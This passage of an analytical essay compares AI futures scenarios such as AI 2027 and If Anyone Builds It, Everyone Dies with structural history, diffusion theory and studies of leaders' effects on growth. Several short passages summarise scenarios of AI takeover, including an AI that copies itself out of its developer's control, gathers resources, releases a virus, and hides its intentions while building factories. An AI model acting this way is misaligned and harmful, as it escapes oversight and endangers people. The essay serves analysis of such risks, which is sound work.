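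Astral Codex Ten offers two defences of the plan. One is that it sets a minimum standard, so anyone who proposes a different AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether the result is at least as good. The other is that advanced AI would create so much wealth that a deal could leave everybody better off. But each side would still care how much the other had. Alexander points out that if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years, and America could easily crush its rival. The plan deals with this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor.

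The minimum-standard defence is reasonable but incomplete. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking even if the patient probably won't. But a prescription also has to be one that a willing patient could follow, and the stipulation about America prevents the scenario from testing that. The scenario makes a serious case that China could have reasons to sign, but it does not show that a well-meaning American government could carry out its side of the agreement, or that its successors would keep to it. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and shared tests for specific dangers, and he thinks that any credible agreement must be able to survive a change of leaders.

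### When the AI or the technology decides

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave even less to human leaders in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The humans in their story make decisions, but an AI called Sable has anticipated or arranged most of them. Sable, trained by a company called Galvanic, develops aims of its own, copies itself out of the company's control, and gathers money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered virus, and people respond by giving AI more computing power to search for treatments.

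*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a structural argument, even though Sable seems to be the most powerful individual in any of these scenarios. The title uses the word "anyone" because the book argues that it makes no difference which company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also argues that almost any goals training happened to produce would give a superintelligence reasons to gather resources and remove threats, so a different system in Sable's place would also have turned on humanity. The book presents the story as one possible path to a nearly certain ending. It argues that human choice matters a great deal, but only before anyone builds the system, and so it calls for an international ban.

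This is a bolder claim than the one in *AI 2027*, where a slower and more careful company does build a safe superintelligence. The two groups agree that competition leads companies to take risks. They disagree mainly about a technical question, which is whether researchers could make a superintelligence safe if they had several extra months and a better approach. If researchers could not, the committee's vote would change little besides the date of the disaster.

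In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the scenarios that vary speed and concentration, invites officials to test a policy against five futures and see whether it holds up in all of them. Each future has two endings. Officials don't have to guess what any particular leader will do, because a policy that works only under one kind of leader, or at one speed of progress, would fail the test.

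The two endings of "The Plateau" diverge on the result of a training run, not on a decision. In 2027 a leading company called FrontierAI gambles on a run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. The managers make the same bet in both endings. In one, the new system is only slightly better, investors leave, and society has time to adapt. In the other, the bet succeeds, and within four months an American rival has a similar system. After a fierce internal debate, the rival releases it, with built-in safeguards, for anyone to download. Outsiders remove the safeguards by December, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

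The rival's managers do make a consequential choice when they release the model, but they get the chance only because the training run succeeded. Whether more computing power would produce a better AI depended on the technology, not on anyone's wisdom or courage. *AI 2027* has no branch that depends on whether the research succeeds, since it succeeds in both endings. The events of 2026 have already counted against "The Plateau", in which progress has largely levelled off by the end of that year. But the set, produced by the same method, also includes futures in which progress is fast.

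In "Big AI", another of the five, conditions play a similar role. Computing power becomes the main limit on progress, a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting freely available models, and investors demand closed systems. A few companies end up in control, although nobody planned it. Such stories have the opposite weakness to Plan A's. Officials can learn from them which pressures to prepare for, but less about which decision might have relieved those pressures or who could have made it.

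| Scenario | What varies | What stays fixed | Whose choice matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | The committee's vote to continue or slow down | Fast progress, rivalry with China, America's lead in chips, a misaligned Agent-4 | Two unnamed committee members, then the President and the people who control the AI |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) | The number of American companies close to the lead | Rapid progress towards superhuman AI | Leaders of several competing companies, each with little time to spare |
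| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | American decisions, which are all good | China's incentives, the concentrated supply of chips, distrust between the two countries | American presidents, Congress and voters over more than a decade, and China's leaders |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | The details of how the AI wins | Current training methods, which produce an AI with the wrong goals | Whoever could stop a superintelligence from being built, then the AI |
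| Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios (2025) | The speed of progress and the number of leading developers | Commercial pressure and international rivalry, in varying strengths | Mostly companies and governments reacting to events, though in "The Plateau" the technology decides which ending follows |

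## What structural historians would predict instead

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute much of what happens to conditions that can determine outcomes within months, such as chip supplies and a rival's progress. Structural historians and social scientists have mostly studied conditions that act more slowly, such as how governments raise money for war or how long factories take to adopt a new machine. Two of them, Peter Turchin and Jeffrey Ding, have published forecasts about AI. Fernand Braudel died in 1985 and Charles Tilly in 2008, and Theda Skocpol developed her theory in the 1970s to explain revolutions in peasant societies. Any AI forecast attributed to these three is an inference from their work.

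### Three speeds of history

In *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949), the French historian Braudel divided the past into three layers that change at different speeds. Geography and climate hardly change over centuries. Populations, prices and empires rise and fall over decades. Battles, treaties and royal decisions take days or months, and Braudel compared them to foam on the tide. He discussed Philip II only in the last part of the book.

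The slow layers limit what events can achieve. In October 1571 a fleet from Spain, Venice and the Papal States destroyed most of the Ottoman navy at Lepanto. The Ottomans had timber, shipyards and money, so they built a new fleet within a year, and in 1573 Venice made peace and gave up Cyprus. Braudel thought the battle still mattered because it ended the belief that the Ottomans could not lose at sea, but it did not change which states could afford a navy.

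For AI, the fast layer would include new models, summits and votes like the Oversight Committee's, while power grids, chip factories and technical education change much more slowly. Braudel's scheme implies that a country with plenty of electricity, chips and engineers will recover from falling behind, as the Ottomans did, and that a country without them will not keep a lead for long. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree, since a chip shortage holds China back in both their endings.

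The takeover scenarios differ from Braudel on how quickly research can progress. Once AI makes work on algorithms 25 times as fast, two decades of progress take about ten months, and a change that belonged to Braudel's middle layer becomes an event. Braudel showed that many things had changed slowly in the past, but he gave no reason why research must always progress slowly.

### What rivalry does to the state

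Skocpol, an American sociologist, compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) and argued that revolutionaries do not make revolutions. In her account, a government comes under military or economic pressure from stronger foreign rivals. It tries to raise taxes or reform the economy to keep up, but powerful landowners block it. The administration and the army then collapse, which allows peasants to revolt, and new leaders eventually build a stronger state than the old one.

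France fits this well. Wars against Britain had left the monarchy close to bankruptcy, and in 1787 an assembly of notables refused to approve the taxes that might have saved it. Japan's leaders faced similar pressure after Commodore Perry's visit, but Japanese landlords had much less power to obstruct them, so the leaders could reform the country from above.

Applied to AI, Skocpol's theory suggests looking at who could refuse the demands of a government trying to keep up with foreign rivals. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President makes five companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and they put up little resistance. On Skocpol's reasoning, the trouble would start here, because such companies have money, lawyers and friends in Congress. Public anger about AI would not bring down a government that could still pay its officials and rely on its army, but it would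 become dangerous if the government was also losing a contest abroad and quarrelling with its richest companies.

Skocpol warned against applying her theory mechanically to other kinds of society, and the Iranian revolution soon proved hard to explain with it. The Shah fell in 1979 although his army was undefeated and his government was rich from oil. Three years later, Skocpol conceded that Iranians had deliberately made this revolution through a mass movement with religious leaders. So a well-organized movement against AI might not have to wait for the state to weaken.

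Tilly, another American sociologist, was more interested in how war builds states up. Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Rulers who wanted to survive needed armies, and paying for them required tax collectors, records and courts. This is close to Allan Dafoe's selection by competition, but Tilly adds that subjects who supplied the money and soldiers could demand something in return. He traced many civil rights and much of representative government to this bargaining.

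Applied to AI, this view implies that governments will take control step by step as they come to see the technology as a matter of war, and will keep most of their new powers afterwards. In *AI 2027* Washington also gets more involved, but it works mainly through OpenBrain, whose managers sit on the key committee. Tilly's rulers would have wanted their own inspectors, budget and taxes. The structural view also allows for agreements between rivals, since European rulers signed treaties constantly. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue their talks on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026.

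Tilly noticed that many twentieth-century governments got their money from oil or their weapons from a foreign patron. These governments had little need to bargain with their own people, and soldiers often ended up in power. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would be in a similar position.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this possibility. The term means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, as institutions replace them with AI that does the work better. This can happen without any AI plotting against people. The paper argues that institutions have reliably served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

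They also explain why people might notice this and still fail to stop it. Managers and officials who insist on keeping humans in their jobs lose out to those who don't. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion.

This account has no great men, villains or decisive vote. But most people in it put up with losing almost everything, which would be unusual for a large, educated population.

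Turchin thinks they would not put up with it. He began as a biologist studying insect populations and now looks for regular patterns in the rise and fall of societies. In his November 2023 post *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, he recalled that cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960. This had no political consequences, because horses have strength but no social power. Men without college degrees did better than the horses but worse than other Americans, and they have mostly expressed their discontent by voting for populists.

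In Turchin's theory, which builds on work by Jack Goldstone, poor people seldom make a revolution without organizers. The organizers come from elite overproduction, his term for a society having more people seeking elite positions than there are positions. AI threatens people with advanced degrees, and Turchin worried most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Among new law graduates who reported a salary, about a quarter started at around $190,000 and about half at around $60,000, with hardly anybody in between. Many in the lower group owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He expected a huge destabilizing shock over roughly a decade, and wrote that societies in this position have usually ended up with a revolution, a civil war or both.

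Some of Turchin's evidence is weak. He points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro had trained as lawyers, but so have many politicians who never tried to overthrow a government. Lincoln, who is also on his list, fought to hold a state together. Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, calls the idea of elite overproduction conceptually confused and empirically false. It is certainly hard to count the people who wanted an elite position, since a law graduate may have hoped only for a quiet practice in a small town. Another writer, applying Turchin's model to AI in Small Wars Journal (2025), suggested that workers harmed by earlier automation might feel graduates were getting what they deserved. That would make it harder for the two groups to join forces, and Turchin thinks change requires both.

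Turchin and Kulveit's group disagree about whether people who lose their jobs keep any power. Both could be right at different times. If AI replaces lawyers before it replaces soldiers, police officers and civil servants, the lawyers can still sue, organize strikes and win elections. A revolt after all these replacements would have much less power. Turchin's decade runs until about 2033. In *AI 2027* the decisive vote takes place in October 2027, so on that timetable most of his lawyers would lose their jobs too late to influence it.

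### Jedlička on the missing conflict

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects to accounts of gradual disempowerment mainly because they include no revolt. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In her "perfect storm", several lesser harms build up together until society collapses: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance with a loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. She compares society to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

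Jedlička approves of both accounts for including the economy, politics and culture, but thinks they remain technologically deterministic. In his reading, the feedback they contain only makes matters worse. For instance, a fall in trust weakens institutions, and weaker institutions lose more trust. Neither account includes much negative feedback, in which the harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. He blames their reliance on systems theory, which describes how parts of a society affect one another but is poor at describing conflict between groups that want different things.

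He lists the social mechanisms he thinks the takeover scenarios leave out. The first group concerns how people interpret events. People act on what they believe is happening, and this can make the belief true. A false rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. If enough people come to believe that AI caused their layoffs, the political effect is much the same even if the real cause was bad management.

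Beliefs can then produce organized movements and countermovements. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", AI entrepreneurs and the many people whose jobs depend on them, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. He also notes that the people affected are often skilled professionals who are good at organizing.

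Institutions supply two more mechanisms. First, early choices can become very hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial dispute over railway track width, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička thinks decisions about training data or releasing models openly could last in the same way. Second, institutions differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more, the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has left much to the industry, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different reactions.

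The last group is psychological. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them politically. In one experiment he describes, children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people may oppose AI companions, because people who feel that something threatens their freedom often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

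Jedlička's main idea follows from these mechanisms. The technological singularity is the supposed moment when AI begins to improve beyond human control. He proposes a separate "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause by expecting the technological one, and which could come first. If enough people think superintelligence is near, they may force governments to stop it, and the prediction would then prevent itself from coming true. They may also fail, and he thinks a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. A reaction counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protests and delays do not qualify.

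This is a useful correction, but it is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and give reasons for expecting it to fail. Jedlička has to show that political organization can work faster than the competition that displaces those who resist. His historical cases show that resistance is common but give less evidence about whether it succeeds. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made that a capital crime, and mechanization continued. He might have made more of the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites on them, concluded that farmers did not bring threshing machines back on the old scale. But the farm labourers faced scattered employers who could do without the machines for a while, unlike two governments racing for military advantage.

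He also admits that his list is not a predictive model. His mechanisms could produce a halt, a civil conflict, a loyal AI-loving public or little change, so almost any outcome would be consistent with them. They would be more informative if someone specified which mechanism should be strongest in which country.

Jedlička's complaint about missing politics applies beyond the two accounts he chose. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, social agency, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched in September 2024 and excluded books and blogs, so their finding doesn't cover the more detailed scenarios published since. Jedlička thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than the gradual accounts, because it includes an arms race and countries that develop at different speeds.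 A story with named companies and a vote can contain more social history than one in which systems determine what everybody does.

### How fast use spreads

Even without any resistance, AI might change society slowly because organizations take time to learn to use it well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on this kind of slow adoption. His subject is general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from these technologies by spreading them widely, whoever made the breakthrough. Spreading them depends on having many ordinary engineers, and colleges and technical associations to train and connect them.

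Germany, for example, had the best chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by putting machine tools and standard methods into factories of every kind. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but computers spread faster through American business and Japan never caught up.

Electricity shows why this takes so long. American cities had power stations in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, and that share took about another twenty years to reach half. At first, factory owners swapped a steam engine for one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which required new designs and people who understood them.

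Ding has applied the theory to AI himself. He thought the United States was better placed than China to develop the broad base of skills that AI requires, and argued in 2023 that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower because it was weak at spreading innovations. In "Engines of Power", written with Dafoe, he forecast that AI would transform armed forces profoundly but after a delay, and that countries with a strong AI industry would benefit most. If a technology takes twenty years to spread, a three-month lead in inventing it is little more than 1% of that time, yet a lead of that size decides who controls the world in *AI 2027*.

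In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is "devoid of politics", although spreading a technology creates losers who may try to stop it. He adds that it is hard to predict which technologies will prove general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen also ask whether governments can put up barriers to a technology's spread, and mention Washington's efforts to block renewable energy.

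China has meanwhile been trying to compete on adoption, which Ding considers decisive. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a policy of promoting cheap models that anyone can download and getting other countries to use them. Ding's theory concerns productivity at home, so foreign downloads are not quite the right measure. But if Chinese hospitals and factories learned to use AI effectively before American ones did, his forecast for the two countries would be wrong, while his theory would look rather good. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman says that being first will probably matter only in some areas.

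The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about the speed of change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. They point out that many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume instead that a superintelligence would overcome these limits.

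Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for research and six for clinical trials. If AI makes the research 25 times as fast, it takes about two months, but the drug still takes more than six years. Speeding up the research further would save at most about two months. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, and they criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

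### The scenario writers' reply

Kokotajlo and colleagues can accept most of this and answer that the research they care about does not depend on hospitals adopting AI. An AI company that automates its own research invents the improved system and is also the first to use it. It does not need clinical trials or a new generation of engineers, and it can install the system throughout its data centres in days. A power station could not design a better power station or train electricians, but AI may be able to do something like both. Wei and Solingen raise the same possibility when they ask whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers and copying itself.

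Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing for this loop. They think AI has improved much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. Such results can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If the agents start to pass, a large part of the case for slow change will no longer apply to AI research, though it may still apply to other fields, such as dentistry.

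The second part of the reply is that an AI takeover doesn't require everyone to use AI. In *AI 2027*, the systems gain power because one company, a few government departments and the armed forces rely on them. A few thousand enthusiastic users in institutions like these would be enough, even if most schools and small businesses had barely changed. Slow adoption elsewhere gives the public little protection and may leave it with less reason to pay attention.

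But a system that has outwitted a few thousand officials still depends on chips, electricity and people to maintain them. A chip factory takes years to build, and speeding up research on algorithms 25-fold does not speed up construction. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI directs the building of robot factories in special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules. The longer this building takes, the longer the AI must hide its intentions and keep humans cooperative. Slow construction might considerably delay the visible takeover without changing when the point of no return comes.

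### Comparing the forecasts

The table compares these forecasts with *AI 2027* and gives a sign that would help tell them apart. "Published" means the authors have applied the model to AI themselves.

| Question | *AI 2027* | Structural forecast | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads, and by how much? | OpenBrain, by months, which is enough | The United States, through broad skills and over decades (Ding, published); short leads fade (Braudel, inferred) | Whether a company a few months ahead gains anything its rivals cannot match within a year |
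| What does the state do? | It works through one company and a joint committee | It builds its own AI administration (Tilly, inferred) and meets resistance from rich companies (Skocpol, inferred) | A permanent agency with its own inspectors and revenue, and companies that defy it in court |
| Does the public resist? | Protest helps to create the committee but cannot control the result | Displaced graduates lead serious unrest by about 2033 (Turchin, published) | Unemployed lawyers and programmers running parties or strikes that also attract manual workers |
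| How fast does use spread? | AI-run industry grows rapidly within a year or so of the vote | Over years or decades, as organizations change (Ding and Kapoor and colleagues, published) | How many hospitals and factories have reorganized their work around AI, beyond buying it |
| Does a pause last? | The slowdown lasts months, because China is close behind | Only while each side can check the other (selection by competition, inferred) | A pause that survives a new president and a rival's new model |
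| Is there one decisive moment? | Yes, the vote in October 2027 | No, there are years of crisis with several ways out (Turchin, inferred) | Whether governments can still reverse a major decision about AI a year later |

The two sides hardly differ about the pause. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think that without an enforceable deal, competition would soon end a slowdown, which is why they later included one in Plan A. A pause could also come through Jedlička's social singularity, in which the public imposes a halt that no government planned. His point about national differences makes this less reassuring, since a revolt that stopped development in one country could give another the lead.

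Turchin's work on earlier crises suggests what structural historians would predict about the decisive moment. Turchin (2025), in *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, compares a society heading for crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley. The ball is very hard to stop or deflect until it reaches the crisis, where the valley opens and many paths lead out. Some paths are much less bloody than others, but most involve a long period of disorder. Individuals could therefore matter a good deal in these crises, but over years and in many different places. This fits a world in which people can correct their mistakes. If a misaligned superintelligence can end human control within weeks, people may have time to take only one of those paths.

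### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper would have distrusted both columns of forecasts. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. Predicting the content of next year's discovery would require making it now. So nobody can predict the course of history as far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper applied the argument to machines as well as human scientists, since neither can work out their own future results in advance.

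In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, Turchin (2026) blames the failure of long-range forecasts on mathematical chaos, as in Lorenz's butterfly effect, and denies that human creativity is the main problem. He cites studies that predict people's movements from their phones, and Centaur, a computer model that predicts how people behave in psychological experiments. He was answering a biologist, and his answer would not work against Popper, because someone could predict a scientist's daily routine perfectly without knowing what the scientist would discover.

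The objection weakens *AI 2027* more than it weakens Tilly or Ding. The scenario's timetable depends on how much each new idea will speed up the search for the next one, and nobody has had those ideas yet. Forecasters can extend a trend, such as the falling cost of computing, without knowing which inventions will continue it, but Popper distinguished trends from laws because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The objection also weakens the structural forecasts somewhat, because they assume that states will go on needing taxpayers and companies will go on needing engineers, and future discoveries in AI could make either assumption false.

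Popper thought economists could properly predict what would happen under stated conditions, and most of the structural forecasts can take that form. For example, whenever a government stops needing its citizens' labour, it will bargain with them less. Popper also noticed that a prediction can help cause or prevent the event it predicts. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father helped fulfil a prophecy by trying to escape it. Jedlička's social singularity would be an Oedipus effect on a very large scale. *AI 2027* may already have had a small one, since its readers include the Vice President of the United States.

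## What studies of leaders' deaths and selection show

Any forecast of what a president or chief executive will do includes a guess about how much would change if somebody else held the post, which economists and political scientists have tried to measure. They cannot simply compare how countries fared under different leaders, because a country's circumstances affect who leads it. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom than in a recession, and coups are rarer in countries whose economies are growing fast. A country that did well under one president for eight years may have kept that president only because it was doing well. A fair test needs changes of leader that were unrelated to how the country was doing.

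### Leaders who died in office

Deaths from illness and accidents come close to that. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) examined the national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They found 77 who had died this way in office, including Mao Zedong and Harold Holt, an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving. They had enough economic data to study 57 of the deaths. Earlier economic growth did not predict when leaders died, so the timing does seem to have been random.

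Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per head over the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Overall, growth neither rose nor fell, as one would expect if good leaders follow bad ones about as often as the reverse. They looked instead for unusually large changes in either direction. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, and 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In many other countries, growth changed little.

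Across the 57 deaths, the variance of these changes was 31% larger than it would normally be. Jones and Olken used this to estimate how much leaders differ:

effect = √[(*J* − 1) × *σ*² / (*T* × (1 − *ρ*))]

Here *J* is the ratio of the observed variance to the normal variance, *σ* is the standard deviation of yearly growth, *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, and *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The result is how much yearly growth changes with one standard deviation of leader quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a leader one standard deviation above average is better for growth than about five leaders in six.

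With *J* = 1.312, *σ* = 6 percentage points, *T* = 5 and no correlation between successive leaders, the formula gives about 1.5 percentage points a year, in line with Jones and Olken's own figure of 1.47. The result would be 1.04 if good leaders always followed bad ones (*ρ* = −1), and more than 1.47 if leaders tend to resemble their predecessors.

That range does not allow for sampling error, which is large with only 57 deaths. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a variance this large about 6% of the time. On a second test, which uses only the rank of each change, that probability is about 2%. The evidence that leaders affect growth is fairly good, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 1.5 points.

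Small differences in growth add up. If a country's income per head grew by 2% a year under an average leader, it would be 22% higher after ten years. Under a leader one standard deviation better, it would grow by 3.47% a year and end up 41% higher. The country would then be about 15% richer than under the average leader, or 11% richer on the lower figure of 1.04 points. This assumes that the leader stays for the whole decade and that the effect does not fade, whereas Jones and Olken mainly measured five-year periods.

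A gap of 15% equals about seven years of ordinary growth, which is a lot for one person to add. But average incomes in rich and poor countries can differ more than tenfold, so a structural historian could accept the estimate without conceding much.

### Assassins who missed

People try to kill leaders more often during wars and other crises, so countries that lose a leader to an assassin already differ from other countries before the killing. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) therefore compares successful assassination attempts with failed ones, because luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin and he had to catch a train.

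In a 2007 draft, Jones and Olken counted 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They concentrated on the 251 in which the attacker actually used the weapon, 59 of which killed the leader. A year after an attempt on an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to have moved to democracy if the autocrat had died than if he had survived. The difference was 19 points after ten years and had largely faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader made no detectable difference to a country's institutions. Some of the gap could come from surviving autocrats cracking down on their opponents, but most of it seems to come from the deaths.

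The results for war were less clear. Killing the leader seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weak evidence that it shortened large ones. It had no detectable effect on whether new wars began. Jones and Olken suggested that, taken literally, this means the First World War might have started even if Franz Ferdinand had lived. But he was not a national leader, so he is not in their data, and an average over many assassination attempts cannot settle a single case. The average also does not address Lebow's argument that Franz Ferdinand was the man most likely to have prevented the war.

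### Telling leadership from luck

Some leaders will preside over good years by luck alone. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) measured how much of leaders' apparent influence luck could explain. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served between 1876 and 2010, keeping the length of each leader's term the same. Then they matched the shuffled leaders to the country's actual growth.

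The real order of leaders accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth. Shuffled orders accounted for 24.4% on average, even though they mostly paired leaders with times when they were not in power. So a historian who credits leaders with whatever happened while they were in office mostly mistakes trends and noise for their effects. But only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles accounted for as much of the variation as the real order, which is strong evidence that leaders had some effect.

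Berry and Fowler used simulations to estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They multiplied this by the standard deviation of growth, 6 percentage points, and got about 1.5 points a year, almost the same as the estimate from leaders' deaths. The match may be partly a coincidence. If the 24% is a share of the variance, the usual method is to multiply the standard deviation by the square root of that share, which would give an effect of nearly 3 points.

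They also tested the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies on nine financial measures, including profits, investment and debt. Only cash holdings gave a statistically significant result, and nine independent tests would produce at least one by luck more than a third of the time. Sports coaches, by contrast, clearly affected how many games their teams won. The test can therefore detect the influence of a person in charge, so its failure to do so for chief executives is some evidence that they had little effect on these measures.

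Easterly and Pennings tried to identify which national leaders had been good or bad for growth. In *Leader Value Added* they found few whose effect was statistically significant, and concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a measure of what the leader contributed. This does not contradict the other studies, because data on many leaders together can show that some of them affect growth even when there is too little data on each leader to tell which ones.

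### Inbred kings

Studies of deaths and shuffled leaders can show that it mattered who was in charge, but they do not measure the leaders' personal qualities, which must account for the difference if great-man theory is right. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, tested whether such qualities mattered using 339 European monarchs who reigned between about 1000 and 1800. Monarchs inherited their thrones regardless of ability, which removes much of the selection problem.

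Early in the twentieth century, the historian Frederick Adams Woods had rated the monarchs' mental ability and how well their states did. Woods might have thought a king clever because his kingdom prospered, so Ottinger and Voigtländer also used inbreeding to predict ability. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries without knowing the harm it did, and could not have worked out how closely a couple was related. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and his niece, but earlier marriages between relatives made him as inbred as a child of siblings.

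A one-standard-deviation increase in a monarch's ability raised the state's territory by about 16% during a reign and its urban population by 14%. More able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from before the parents' generation, in case royal families married cousins when their states were already in trouble. Converted to a percentage, the estimated gain in territory was about 24%, with a 95% range of very roughly 7% to 42%.

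This is better evidence for the importance of personal qualities than anything Carlyle offered, but it concerns bad rulers more than great ones. The damage came from the most inbred three-tenths of the monarchs. Comparing badly inbred kings with ordinary ones can show how much harm incapable rulers do, but it shows little about how much an exceptional ruler would add.

### Star scientists and the Model T

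*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) applies similar methods to science, examining what happened to fields of biology and medicine after a leading scientist died early. In a 2015 working paper on 452 such scientists, Azoulay and colleagues found that the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field afterwards, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average. Many of these other researchers were newcomers, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

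The stars were replaceable in the broad sense that the work continued without them. But they had influenced its direction, partly because outsiders were reluctant to challenge them while they were alive. Lists of multiple discoveries would miss this influence because they record who made a discovery but not which ideas were delayed.

The evidence for industry is less direct. In *The Model T*, Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025) partly credit the Model T for Americans taking to the car sooner than other people, and for the car's change from a luxury into a mass-market product between 1909 and 1919. Ford began to mass-produce the Model T in 1913, and by 1917 it made up more than 40% of American cars. In a 2023 version of the paper, they compared states and counties and found signs that it had opened up a new market among farmers and in poorer areas. Tariffs and the difficulty of producing outside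 Detroit kept it from doing as well abroad.

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026) cites this work for the stronger claim that the Model T largely explains early American car ownership, and ranks Henry Ford as the most powerful tycoon in American history. But the Model T's effect doesn't show how much Ford himself mattered. No random event removed him in 1907, so we can't observe whether another manufacturer would have made a cheap car for farmers a few years later. The importance of tariffs also suggests that Ford would have had much less effect with the same design in another country.

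### Where leaders matter most

Most of these results suggest that leaders matter more where fewer institutions constrain them. In Jones and Olken's study of natural deaths, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points among autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them. Berry and Fowler found an effect of about 2 points in countries that were always autocracies, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and little sign of an effect in countries that were always democracies.

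These comparisons are weaker than they look. Finding an effect in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, because the data for the second group may have been too noisy to show the effect. Easterly and Pennings found that leaders with a significant effect on growth were no more common in autocracies than in democracies.

The monarchs provide better evidence, because constraints on rulers changed within the same countries while the crown continued to pass by inheritance. In England, the monarch's ability was closely related to the state's performance until 1600, but not afterwards, when Parliament became much stronger. Across Europe, Ottinger and Voigtländer found that the ability of constrained rulers made almost no difference to territory or urban population.

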